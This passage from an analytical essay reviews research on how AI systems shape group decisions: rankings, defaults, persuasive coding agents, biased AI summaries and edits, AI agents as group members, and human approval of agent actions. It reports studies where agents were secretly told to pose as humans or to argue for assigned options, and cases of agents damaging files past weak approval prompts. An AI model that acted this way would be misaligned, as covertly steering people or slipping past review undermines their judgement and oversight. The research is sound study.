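A ranked list removes no options, so it should constrain people less than a shortlist does. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) asked 348 people to pick between 10 and 15 items from each of three catalogues of 150 films, books and podcasts. Some people saw the items in random order, and others saw them in an order chosen by ChatGPT, either with or without information about the person. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or how varied their choices were. This is only partly reassuring about rankings, because the comparison was about popularity and variety, and the order could still have affected which titles people picked. A committee at the end of a long meeting also has less time to scroll than someone browsing for films, and it has to settle on one project.

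A default is an option that takes effect unless someone objects. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, discusses the standard example, in which an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan and lets them opt out. Some people stay in the plan only because they never look at the form. They are free to leave, but leaving takes time and attention. Similarly, the foundation could give the grant to the system's first choice unless a member objects within a week, and busy members would rarely object. Koralus also notes that the evidence for such nudges is disputed, since one analysis found no remaining evidence that they work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

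Systems that argue for an option may have a much larger effect. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin gave experienced analysts data on a fictional advice programme for farms and asked them whether to expand or end it. Fifty of the analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. For each of four choices of method, the researchers randomly selected one of two reasonable options and told the agent to argue for it without distorting the data. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts chose the option the agent argued for 86 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

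The researchers randomised what the agent favoured, so better judgement on the agent's part can't explain the result. Like a shortlist, these choices of method determine which numbers the analyst sees before making a recommendation. But the effect on the recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured something else. If the two groups were about equal in size, each had only around 25 people, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers say the effect was weaker because the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and a fixed threshold for success.

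Figures on who makes decisions can miss AI's influence on the people making them. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to study coding sessions and estimated that people make about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of decisions about how to build it. This suggests that programmers mostly set their own agenda, but the classifier assigns each decision to either the user or Claude, so it may well credit users with choices that Claude talked them into.

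### Summaries and drafts

A one-page summary of a forty-page application has to leave out nearly everything. The system could describe the wetland project as "an ambitious plan from a new team" or as "a plan from an untested team", and both would be accurate. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur draws on experience building AI tools in government to write about this problem. When officials consult the public on a new law, they may use software to label the themes in thousands of replies. There is no single right answer about which themes matter most, and choosing them narrows the range of policies that look reasonable to the person who makes the "final" decision.

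*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. It also asked participants whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them, so that it could compare how well AI-written summaries represented those who thought so and those who did not. The foundation could run a simpler check by asking applicants whether the summary of their project was fair.

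AI systems can also draft what members say to one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models from five families write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original voice and meaning. Software scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The models shifted the opinions expressed in the posts in a consistent direction on most topics, and different families mostly shifted them the same way. When improving posts, Google's Gemma 3 moved them toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism. A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict its edits, since the models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked but tended to edit posts against it.

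Small edits can add up when people respond to one another. In the paper's mathematical model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, with weight *λ*, and what she hears from others, with weight 1 − *λ*. The AI system alters what she hears. In the simplest version, it turns an opinion *x* into

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

where *ν* is the opinion toward which the system pulls, and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the system to an invisible neighbour who influences everybody and never changes position.

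Suppose that all five committee members start at 0.5 on some project, that *λ* is 0.2, and that every message goes through a system with *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 1. One edit moves a message from 0.5 to 0.55. The members adjust to the edited messages, the system edits their new messages, and so on until opinions settle where

*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1)

This gives about 0.64, nearly three times as far from the starting point as a single edit. The numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on how stubborn the members are. If *λ* were 0.8, the group would settle at about 0.51.

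### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind combined drafting with filtering in a system for finding common ground, which it called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It ran on Chinchilla, a language model that is now very dated. A round of deliberation went like this:

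1. About five people privately wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants ranked the statements they received and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produced revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.

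The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator and was offered a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

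The machine also left groups less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

A group can converge without being steered. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view, and the revised statements gave that view a weight of 36 per cent, so the system did not simply side with the majority. In a virtual citizens' assembly that the researchers ran with 200 people representative of the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. The researchers found no significant link between the side that the machine's statements favoured and the direction in which groups moved, but their estimate was slightly positive, so a small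 effect remains possible.

Before people ranked any drafts, the AI system had already filtered them through a simulated election based on predicted votes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example of the number of drafts. Reducing 32 drafts to one takes five bits of selection, all based on those predictions. When the team removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that this hidden step did the most to increase people's endorsement. The follow-up paper acknowledges that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of the result, but adds that the voting rule is easy to inspect and that designers could change it to give minorities more weight.

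Critics have objected to the system's aims as well as its workings. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, observes that a language model also generated the candidate questions, which the designers then vetted, so AI helped to set the agenda. He argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing opinions and ranking statements alone. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related objection by Volpe, who notes that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2024, arguing that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. Their argument answers the objection about consensus better than the one about working alone, since participants never spoke to each other.

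In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI guide before their group discussion. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale before the discussion, compared with 0.30 for people who did a static version of the exercise and 0.24 for a control group. The control group changed its views more during the discussion. The paper acknowledges that the early shift could come from careful thought or from steering by the AI. Randomising which way the guide leaned, as in the experiment with the analysts, would help distinguish the two.

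*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions but still needs people to read, write and come back. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests that such representatives might report an agreement that the people themselves would not have reached.

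### Choices that grow alike

Even a filter that treats each applicant reasonably may make a foundation's awards more alike over time. The larger of the two studies by Matz and colleagues covers about 110,000 choices drawn from the Facebook pages followed by 1,000 Americans. The researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages that a user already followed and asked it to choose one. A "generic" agent had no information about the user, while a "personalised" agent had a profile of her. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

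Both agents leaned slightly toward popular pages, but the effect was more than 2.5 times as large for the generic agent. The personalised agent did more to narrow the range of topics. The comparison is somewhat artificial because the baseline was a random pick between two pages rather than a person's decision. The experiment with films, books and podcasts compared the agents with people's actual choices, and the generic agent again chose much more mainstream items. The personalised agent chose less mainstream items than people did, but its choices were less varied on one of two measures.

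These studies used only OpenAI's models and concerned matters of taste. If the pattern carried over to grants, a generic system would lead many foundations to fund the same popular kinds of project, while a system tuned to one foundation's past awards would keep that foundation distinctive but favor projects like those it had already funded. According to Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026), the data editor of the *Financial Times* has argued that chatbots draw people toward mainstream and expert views, whereas social media draws them toward the fringes. A committee assessing medical evidence might welcome the chatbots' influence, but one looking for unusual research probably would not.

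*Agentic Interactions* also found evidence against convergence. People wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them in an experimental market, and the results were, if anything, more spread out than when people negotiated themselves. The results also varied with who had written the instructions. Clear instructions may prevent convergence. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* reports an informal test in which three Claude models received a list of 20 coffees with no information about the buyer. Each model had to supply its own criteria. Opus 5 picked the same medium roast 48 times out of 50, while the other two favoured a dark roast with the most reviews.

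### Staff and chairs set agendas too

Human staff have always filtered options for the people they serve. Before the foundation bought its AI system, a programme officer might have read the 200 applications and shortlisted ten, perhaps without recording her reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection more generally, arguing that every choice comes in some frame and that it is pointless to wish framing away. Koralus replies that a frame somebody builds for a purpose differs from one that merely arises, as many old cities did without a planner. This distinction seems right, but it does not separate the AI system from the programme officer, whose shortlist was just as deliberate.

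A different shortlist does not prove that people have lost control. As benjosaur notes, different officials would draw different conclusions from the same evidence anyway, so we have to look at how the whole spread of outcomes changes. Scale and shared models matter here because one supplier's model could read the applications for hundreds of foundations, while a programme officer applies her prejudices to only one foundation's.

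Suppose an unusual but excellent project applies to five foundations, and each one's filter wrongly rejects such projects 30 per cent of the time. If a different officer screens applications at each foundation and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the project is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. If all five foundations use the same model with the same instructions, and it always reaches the same judgement, the chance is 30 per cent. Each foundation's error rate is the same in both cases, so no foundation could discover the problem from its own records. Using different instructions or different models would help.

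An AI system's exclusions could be easier to inspect than a person's. A programme officer cannot forget the applications and read them again without the applicants' names. The foundation could run its AI system again without the names in an afternoon, provided it had kept the applications, the instructions and access to the same version of the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues did something similar with "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok. Because X had published how the feature works, they could run it on posts about abortion. Grok supplied supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and they traced the bias to a single guideline from X.

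Many organisations will not be in that position. A supplier may keep its instructions secret or replace the model between grant rounds, and the foundation may delete rejected applications to protect applicants' privacy. The committee would then know less about its shortlist than it did under the programme officer, because members could have asked her why the fishing village was missing.

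## What happens when AI agents join a group as members?

The AI systems in the grant committee have so far worked on the members' material without joining their conversation. An AI agent can also take part as a member, writing messages that the others read and answer. People may pick up its wording or its view of a project long before they vote, whatever voting power the rules give it. Suppose the foundation's two AI systems join the five humans in drafting a sentence stating the grant's purpose. The seven will probably agree on one, but it may be hard to tell whose idea it was.

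In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified version of this problem, in which people and AI agents had to agree on a description of an abstract shape.

### The description game

Groups of 24 played for 40 rounds. In each round, software paired the players at random and showed everyone the same *tangram*, a figure made of seven flat geometric pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. There was no correct answer, and players earned more the closer their sentences matched.

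The human players came from Chinese universities. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that also processes images, and their instructions included only the rules and the goal of earning points.

To score similarity, software turned each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that puts sentences with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two sentences with vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical sentences:

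sim(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|)

*Consensus strength* is the average similarity across all 276 possible pairs of players in the last round.

| AI agents in the group | Humans | Consensus strength | Compared with the all-human group | Who moved further toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.695 | | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | 8.0% stronger | Agents, but too few to be sure |
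| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 23.1% weaker | Humans |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% weaker | Humans |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 4.3% stronger | Humans |

(The values for three and twelve agents, and the last percentage, follow from other figures in the paper.)

Chen and colleagues divide these results into three regimes. A few agents adapted to the humans and helped them agree. With eight or twelve agents, neither side fully adapted to the other and the group stayed divided. With eighteen, the group agreed strongly again, but this time the humans had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape.

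Part of the dip in the middle comes from the number of mixed pairs, those with one human and one agent. If humans and agents had formed two equally close-knit camps, average consensus would have fallen as the number of mixed pairs rose. There are 63 mixed pairs with three agents, 128 with eight, 144 with twelve and 108 with eighteen, so consensus would have dropped slightly with three agents and been weakest at 50 per cent. In fact, it rose with three agents and was weakest at 33.3 per cent.

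The groups at the two ends of the range both reached strong consensus, but on different kinds of words. The group with three agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with eighteen on words like "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each description compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen. Chen and colleagues argue, from earlier research on communication, that lists of geometric parts are harder to remember and harder for newcomers to pick up, but they did not bring in newcomers to test this.

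### Words first, then ideas

To find out who had shaped the final description, Chen and colleagues traced its words and its concepts separately. For *lexical contribution*, they took every word that still appeared in each of the last five rounds and went back to the three rounds in which it had first spread. They counted its uses by agents (*u*_A) and by humans (*u*_H), then divided each count by that side's share of the group (*p*_A and *p*_H):

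*s* = (*u*_A/*p*_A) / (*u*_A/*p*_A + *u*_H/*p*_H)

A score of 0.5 means the average agent and the average human used the word equally often, and a score of 1 means only agents used it.

With eight agents, a third of the group, the average score was 0.607. The score already corrects for the size of each side, so this means that each agent used the new words about one and a half times as often as each human. If every word had the same score, the agents would account for about 44 per cent of the early uses. The paper's main text is therefore misleading when it says that they contributed 60.7 per cent of the final words.

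*Conceptual contribution* applies the same formula to clusters of sentences with similar meanings, so "a rabbit sitting" and "a seated hare" could count as one idea. With eight agents, the score was only about 0.36, so humans were still the main source of ideas even though the agents spread more than their share of the words. But when agents made up 50 per cent of the group, they contributed more to the concepts than to the vocabulary. With eighteen agents, the conceptual score reached 1, so agents accounted for all the early uses of every cluster that survived. The method allowed anywhere from 2 to 30 clusters in a group, so the score of 1 might rest on very few clusters.

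Vocabulary alone can mislead anyone trying to spot AI influence in a real committee. Members who start to use a model's favourite phrases in their drafts may still be expressing their own ideas, so a vocabulary check would indicate influence on their thinking too early. The same check would understate the change in a group like the one with eighteen agents, where the lexical score was lower than the conceptual one.

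### Why people moved and the agents didn't

The agents had a head start in reaching agreement because they all ran on the same model. Their descriptions were already much more alike than the humans' before anyone had seen a partner's sentence. The humans began with many different ideas about the shape and had to work toward a shared description.

Humans also changed more than the agents as they played. In the first 20 rounds, they borrowed more from their partners than the agents did. Later, both sides borrowed less and stuck more closely to their own sentences, but this shift was much larger among humans.

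Because players were paired at random, a human in the group with eighteen agents could expect to meet an agent in about 31 of the 40 rounds, and most of those agents would describe the shape in a similar way. In the group with three agents, a human would meet one in about five rounds. None of the agents had to be unusually persuasive to influence the group. Chen and colleagues also scored how strongly each player pulled others toward that player's previous sentence, and found no significant difference between humans and agents in any group. A few especially influential agents appeared in the groups with twelve and eighteen agents, but Chen and colleagues leave open whether that was chance. The agents' combined effect resembles that of the two AI voters who always vote alike.

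Chen and colleagues then changed the agents themselves, keeping their number at eight in a group of 24. The last column below shows the agents' conceptual contribution divided by their lexical contribution, so a higher number means they had more influence on the ideas relative to the words.

| The eight agents | Consensus strength | Conceptual–lexical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.534 | 0.599 |
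| Told to copy their partners' phrasing | No significant change | 0.342 |
| Told to keep their own phrasing | 9.6% weaker | 1.304 |
| Smaller model (7 billion parameters instead of 32 billion) | 0.725 | 0.462 |

Stubborn agents made it harder for the group to agree but had more influence on the ideas that survived. This fits older research on people. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) cites studies in which committed minorities triggered changes in the conventions of human groups. The agents' commitment, though, came from one extra paragraph in their instructions. If the foundation's supplier wrote a similar paragraph for the two AI members, the five humans would see the AI members' firm opinions but not the instructions behind them.

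More surprisingly, the group agreed better when its AI members ran on the smaller, less capable model. Chen and colleagues explain that this model couldn't keep its wording consistent from round to round, so the humans had no stable wording to move toward and converged among themselves. If that is right, upgrading to a better model could shift influence away from people even if the number of agents stayed the same. But the evidence comes from only two models in one family, both old by 2026 standards.

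### What the participants noticed

After the game, the human players rated how far they agreed with the group's final description and how far they thought AI had led it. People agreed less when they played with eighteen agents than with three. When each of the 21 people in one condition is compared with each of the six in the other, the person with fewer AI partners agreed more in about 87 per cent of pairs (counting ties as half). The person with more AI partners gave the higher rating for AI leadership in about 75 per cent. The difference in agreement is statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), but the difference in AI leadership falls just short of the usual threshold (*p* = 0.060).

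With eighteen agents, the agents' conceptual score was at its maximum, and participants were less happy with the result and somewhat more inclined to credit it to AI. Their impressions therefore moved in the same direction as the measured influence, but the evidence that they noticed the AI's leadership is weak. Participants were not asked whether they felt the description was their own, so the questionnaire provides little evidence about their sense of agency.

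Players also reviewed nine of their own rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a human or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. In the groups with three, eight or twelve agents, they were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. In the group with eighteen agents, they were more willing when they thought so, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. People therefore seemed most willing to follow partners they thought were AIs in the group where they liked the outcome least.

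Chen and colleagues read this as conformity overcoming people's resistance to AI. They found that, across the four mixed groups, players preferred sentences close to the group's average and to their own. A simpler explanation is that players earned money for matching their partners, so when three quarters of the group writes "triangle", a player has a financial reason to write it too. The guesses are also a problem, since a player may have decided that a partner was an AI *because* the sentence seemed odd or unappealing. The reversal depends on just six people, who judged 54 rounds in total.

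### One group of each kind

Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition, as the number of humans in each condition shows. The 8.0 per cent improvement with three agents therefore compares two groups of 24, and another group of 24 humans might have done as well without any AI. The researchers report very small *p*-values for some of these differences. However, the players in each group had spent 40 rounds copying one another, so tests based on those players can't show how much a second group of the same kind would have differed. The researchers don't include this in their list of limitations.

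It mentions that the task was artificial, the pairing was random and the models came from a single family. People have little reason to care whether a tangram is called a rabbit, but committee members who have spent their careers on wetlands might defend their own descriptions of a project far more stubbornly. They also talk repeatedly to the same few people, some of whom have more authority than others. The proportions at which one regime gives way to the next could easily differ with another model or task. With two AI members among seven, the foundation would be at 28.6 per cent, close to the group that agreed least, but it would be unwise to predict much from that.

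The experiment also lacks a comparison that would show how much of the result is due to AI. Six people who join eighteen others with a shared vocabulary will probably adopt it, whether the eighteen are people or AI agents. Eighteen geometry teachers, for example, might also have led the group to "triangle". The main difference is that it is easier to assemble eighteen AI agents that respond alike than eighteen people who do.

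### Teammates nobody recognised

Chen's players knew that they might meet an AI, but Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, placed AI agents in three-member teams without telling the humans. The study covered 905 people in 572 teams, each with zero, one or two AI agents. Each team chatted by text for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking items for survival after a crash landing in the cold, deciding what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma, or inventing a film plot.

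The researchers gave each agent either a supportive or a contrarian persona, and told it to write casually, make occasional small errors and never reveal that it was an AI. Roughly every 25 seconds, each agent had a 50% chance of posting a message, which works out to about a dozen messages per session.

Afterwards, participants correctly identified 30.8 per cent of their AI teammates and mistook 27.6 per cent of their human teammates for AI, so their guesses barely distinguished the two.

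The personas still affected the teams. One contrarian agent working with two humans lowered *psychological safety* (the feeling that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished) by about 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human teams. Raters who didn't know which teams contained AI scored the quality of these teams' discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations but didn't significantly change psychological safety. A second agent did not reliably strengthen these effects. For discussion quality, the results for teams of one human and two agents were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

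Contrarian agents also had a benefit. On the survival task, people who had worked with one other human and a contrarian agent improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams. An argumentative teammate may make a discussion unpleasant but also prompt people to check their reasoning.

Each person did the task alone before and after the discussion, and the study did not measure who steered a joint decision. It shows that an unrecognised agent can change how a meeting feels and what individuals take from it. Lower psychological safety might also shift control if the ecologist keeps an objection to herself because another member attacks every idea. Testing that would need a different experiment.

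An AI teammate's effects may also last after it leaves. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either empathic or formal. When the participants later discussed the work face to face with another person, their language still showed traces of the version they had used. In a second experiment, a voice assistant joined teams of three or four. Its terms spread into the humans' conversation and affected what they paid attention to, even when they reported little trust in it. The researchers counted only terms specific to the AI, to exclude words that anyone doing the task would use. So even if the foundation sent its AI members out of the room before the final discussion, their framing might well still influence the people who remained.

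### How many voices does it take?

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people will sometimes give an obviously wrong answer when everyone around them has given it. Several researchers have since asked whether a group of AI systems exerts similar pressure. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), people who discussed an issue with several AI agents shifted their opinions, but five agents had no more effect than three. Some participants said they wanted to belong to the group.

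In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied decisions that have a right answer. They asked 348 people to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. Participants made a prediction, read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Each adviser was right 70 per cent of the time.

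People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five gave no further benefit. If the advisers had made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would have been right 78.4 per cent of the time and a majority of five 83.7 per cent. But the advisers were all models trained on the same data, so their mistakes probably overlapped. Participants with five advisers also had to read and weigh five explanations.

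How much the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. When they largely agreed, people relied on them too much, including when the advisers were wrong. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. This is a problem for a foundation whose AI members run on the same model, because they will seldom disagree with each other. Making the advisers seem more human did not increase conformity on average.

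AI systems conform as well. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told a model that other participants had all chosen its less preferred option. The model chose that option more often as the number of supposed participants rose to five, but increasing the number from five to ten made little difference. This may help explain why three agents went along with 21 humans in the description game, although those agents met their partners one at a time.

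### Where the experiments disagree

The studies conflict most clearly over whether it matters that people know a member is an AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's reluctance to adopt a supposed AI's words protects human influence, and that hiding an agent's identity removes this protection. Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure alone isn't enough, because the personas had similar effects even after accounting for how well people could spot the agents. But neither experiment compared participants who were told which members were AI with participants who weren't, and being told may affect people differently from guessing.

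In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) compared groups that believed their fourth player was human with groups that knew it was an AI. In both cases, three humans and a simple scripted bot played ten rounds of a game in which each received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half, and the four players split it equally. Each token contributed therefore earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the contributor.

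Among 236 participants, the researchers found no significant difference in cooperation, though they had expected people to cooperate less with the AI. A further test ruled out an effect larger than five tokens in either direction. People mostly responded to what the group had contributed in the previous round and what they themselves had given. The bot's strategy made little difference, whether it always gave everything, always gave nothing or copied the group's average.

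Earlier research on pairs had often found the opposite. Yasseri and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the token experiment, describe a study by Ishowo-Oloko and others in which bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate, but lost this advantage once the partner knew they were bots. Yasseri and colleagues conclude in their review that AI neither consistently weakens nor strengthens cooperation.

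Much of the difference is probably due to what people could see. In the token game, players saw only the group's total, so they could not single out the AI's contribution and discount it. In the description game, every sentence came from one identifiable partner. A committee is more like the description game when members speak in turn, and more like the token game when software merges everyone's comments into a single draft. The ecologist might know that two members are AI systems but be unable to tell which sentences in the merged draft are theirs.

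Results on variety also look contradictory. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o in networks where each chose a neighbour's short story and rewrote it. Over 25 rounds, stories in the AI-only network became less varied, while those in the half-human, half-AI network became more varied and ended up the most diverse of all. The humans tended to keep the original story's hero, John, and his lost keys, while the AI rewrote the stories around cosmic themes.

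Something similar happened in Chen's half-and-half group, where humans and agents also held on to different ideas. That counted as a failure in Chen's game because it rewarded agreement, whereas Shiiku and colleagues had asked for creative changes. A committee might want creativity and agreement at different times. Mixed membership could help while members are gathering ideas about what the grant should achieve, then make it harder for them to settle on one sentence.

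*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a language model as a facilitator instead of a member. In small groups, 414 people chose between candidates, some with the model's help and some without. When the model facilitated the whole group, the facts in favour of the best candidate reached more people, but groups were less likely to act on them. When it worked with individuals, fewer people had all the facts, but nearly every group in which at least one person had good reason to prefer the best candidate chose that candidate.

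## Does the person who approves a decision control it?

A person usually gives the final approval, whatever AI systems contribute to a discussion. Suppose the committee has chosen the wetland project, and an AI agent has prepared the contract and the payment. The ecologist chairs the committee this year, and the committee pays nothing until she signs. She can formally stop any award, but she controls the outcome only if she would refuse to sign when something was wrong.

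An approver who refused every proposal would block the good ones as well as the bad. Judging an approver therefore requires knowing both the share of bad proposals she refuses and the share of good ones she approves.

### What a signature depends on

An approver can tell good proposals from bad ones and act on the difference only with information, time, competence, the authority to refuse and a reason to use that authority. The signed contract would look the same if any of these were missing.

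| What the ecologist needs | How it can fail while she still signs |
|---|---|
| Information | The payment screen shows an amount and a name, but not that the agent changed the bank details yesterday |
| Time | Forty contracts arrive on the last afternoon of the financial year |
| Competence | The contract turns on a point of tax law |
| Authority to refuse | She can send a contract back for corrections, but only the director can cancel an award |
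| A reason to refuse | Refusing means a week of extra work, and nobody ever asks about the contracts she approved |

She needs all five at once, and plenty of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. Extra time doesn't help her if the screen hides the change of bank details. If each requirement held in nine decisions out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 per cent of decisions (0.9⁵).

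*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested how much the first requirement matters. An action can look harmless by itself but complete a series of steps that the user would never have allowed. Participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional approval prompt and 39 with a chronological log of the relevant facts. When a display arranged the same facts around their consequences, they approved 29, though this further drop could easily be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7 per cent with the conventional prompt to 85.8 per cent with the last display. Missing information therefore explained many of the bad approvals, but participants still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even when the last display showed them the facts.

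*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval prompt had shown a command but not its effects. A request to run "setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 cases, the user had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often review works.

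Having someone more senior approve decisions addresses competence and authority but may leave less time for each decision. According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The senior engineers probably know what to look for, but AI increases the number of changes they have to review in the same working day.

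### Automation bias and "cognitive surrender"

Even an approver who has all five may not look closely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists have studied it since the 1990s, at first mostly in aviation. They distinguish errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which someone does the wrong thing because the machine recommended it. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

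Those systems steered, warned or recommended. A chatbot also gives reasons, which could make its mistakes easier to spot or more convincing. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do with a chatbot's answers when some are wrong. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

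In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, each with a short explanation. People could consult it as much as they liked and write any answer they wanted.

People with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

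Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for cases where a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator, where the person hands over only part of the problem and keeps reasoning about it.

The figure of 79.8 per cent measures agreement, so it overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, so some of those who agreed with it would have made the same mistake alone. The experiment allows a better estimate because it randomly varied who had access to the chatbot and when its answers were wrong. Access to the chatbot when it was wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 52.8 per cent of cases in which people opened the chat, the wrong advice turned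 about 27 correct answers into mistakes in every 100 consultations, which is still a large effect.

It is also hard to tell from an answer whether a participant surrendered. She may have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and been fooled by it. That is a different failing from not thinking, and would need a different remedy.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They did worse, but they were no more likely to follow wrong advice (72.3 per cent, compared with 74.6 per cent without a timer). In the third, the researchers paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them into a $20 lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent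 in the control group. They also followed good advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious.

The third experiment changed pay and feedback together, so we can't tell which helped. If it was mainly the feedback, most approvers are in a worse position than the participants were. The ecologist, for example, will not learn for a year or more whether the wetland project worked, and she will never learn what a rejected project would have done. In other experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

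### How often people approve an agent's actions

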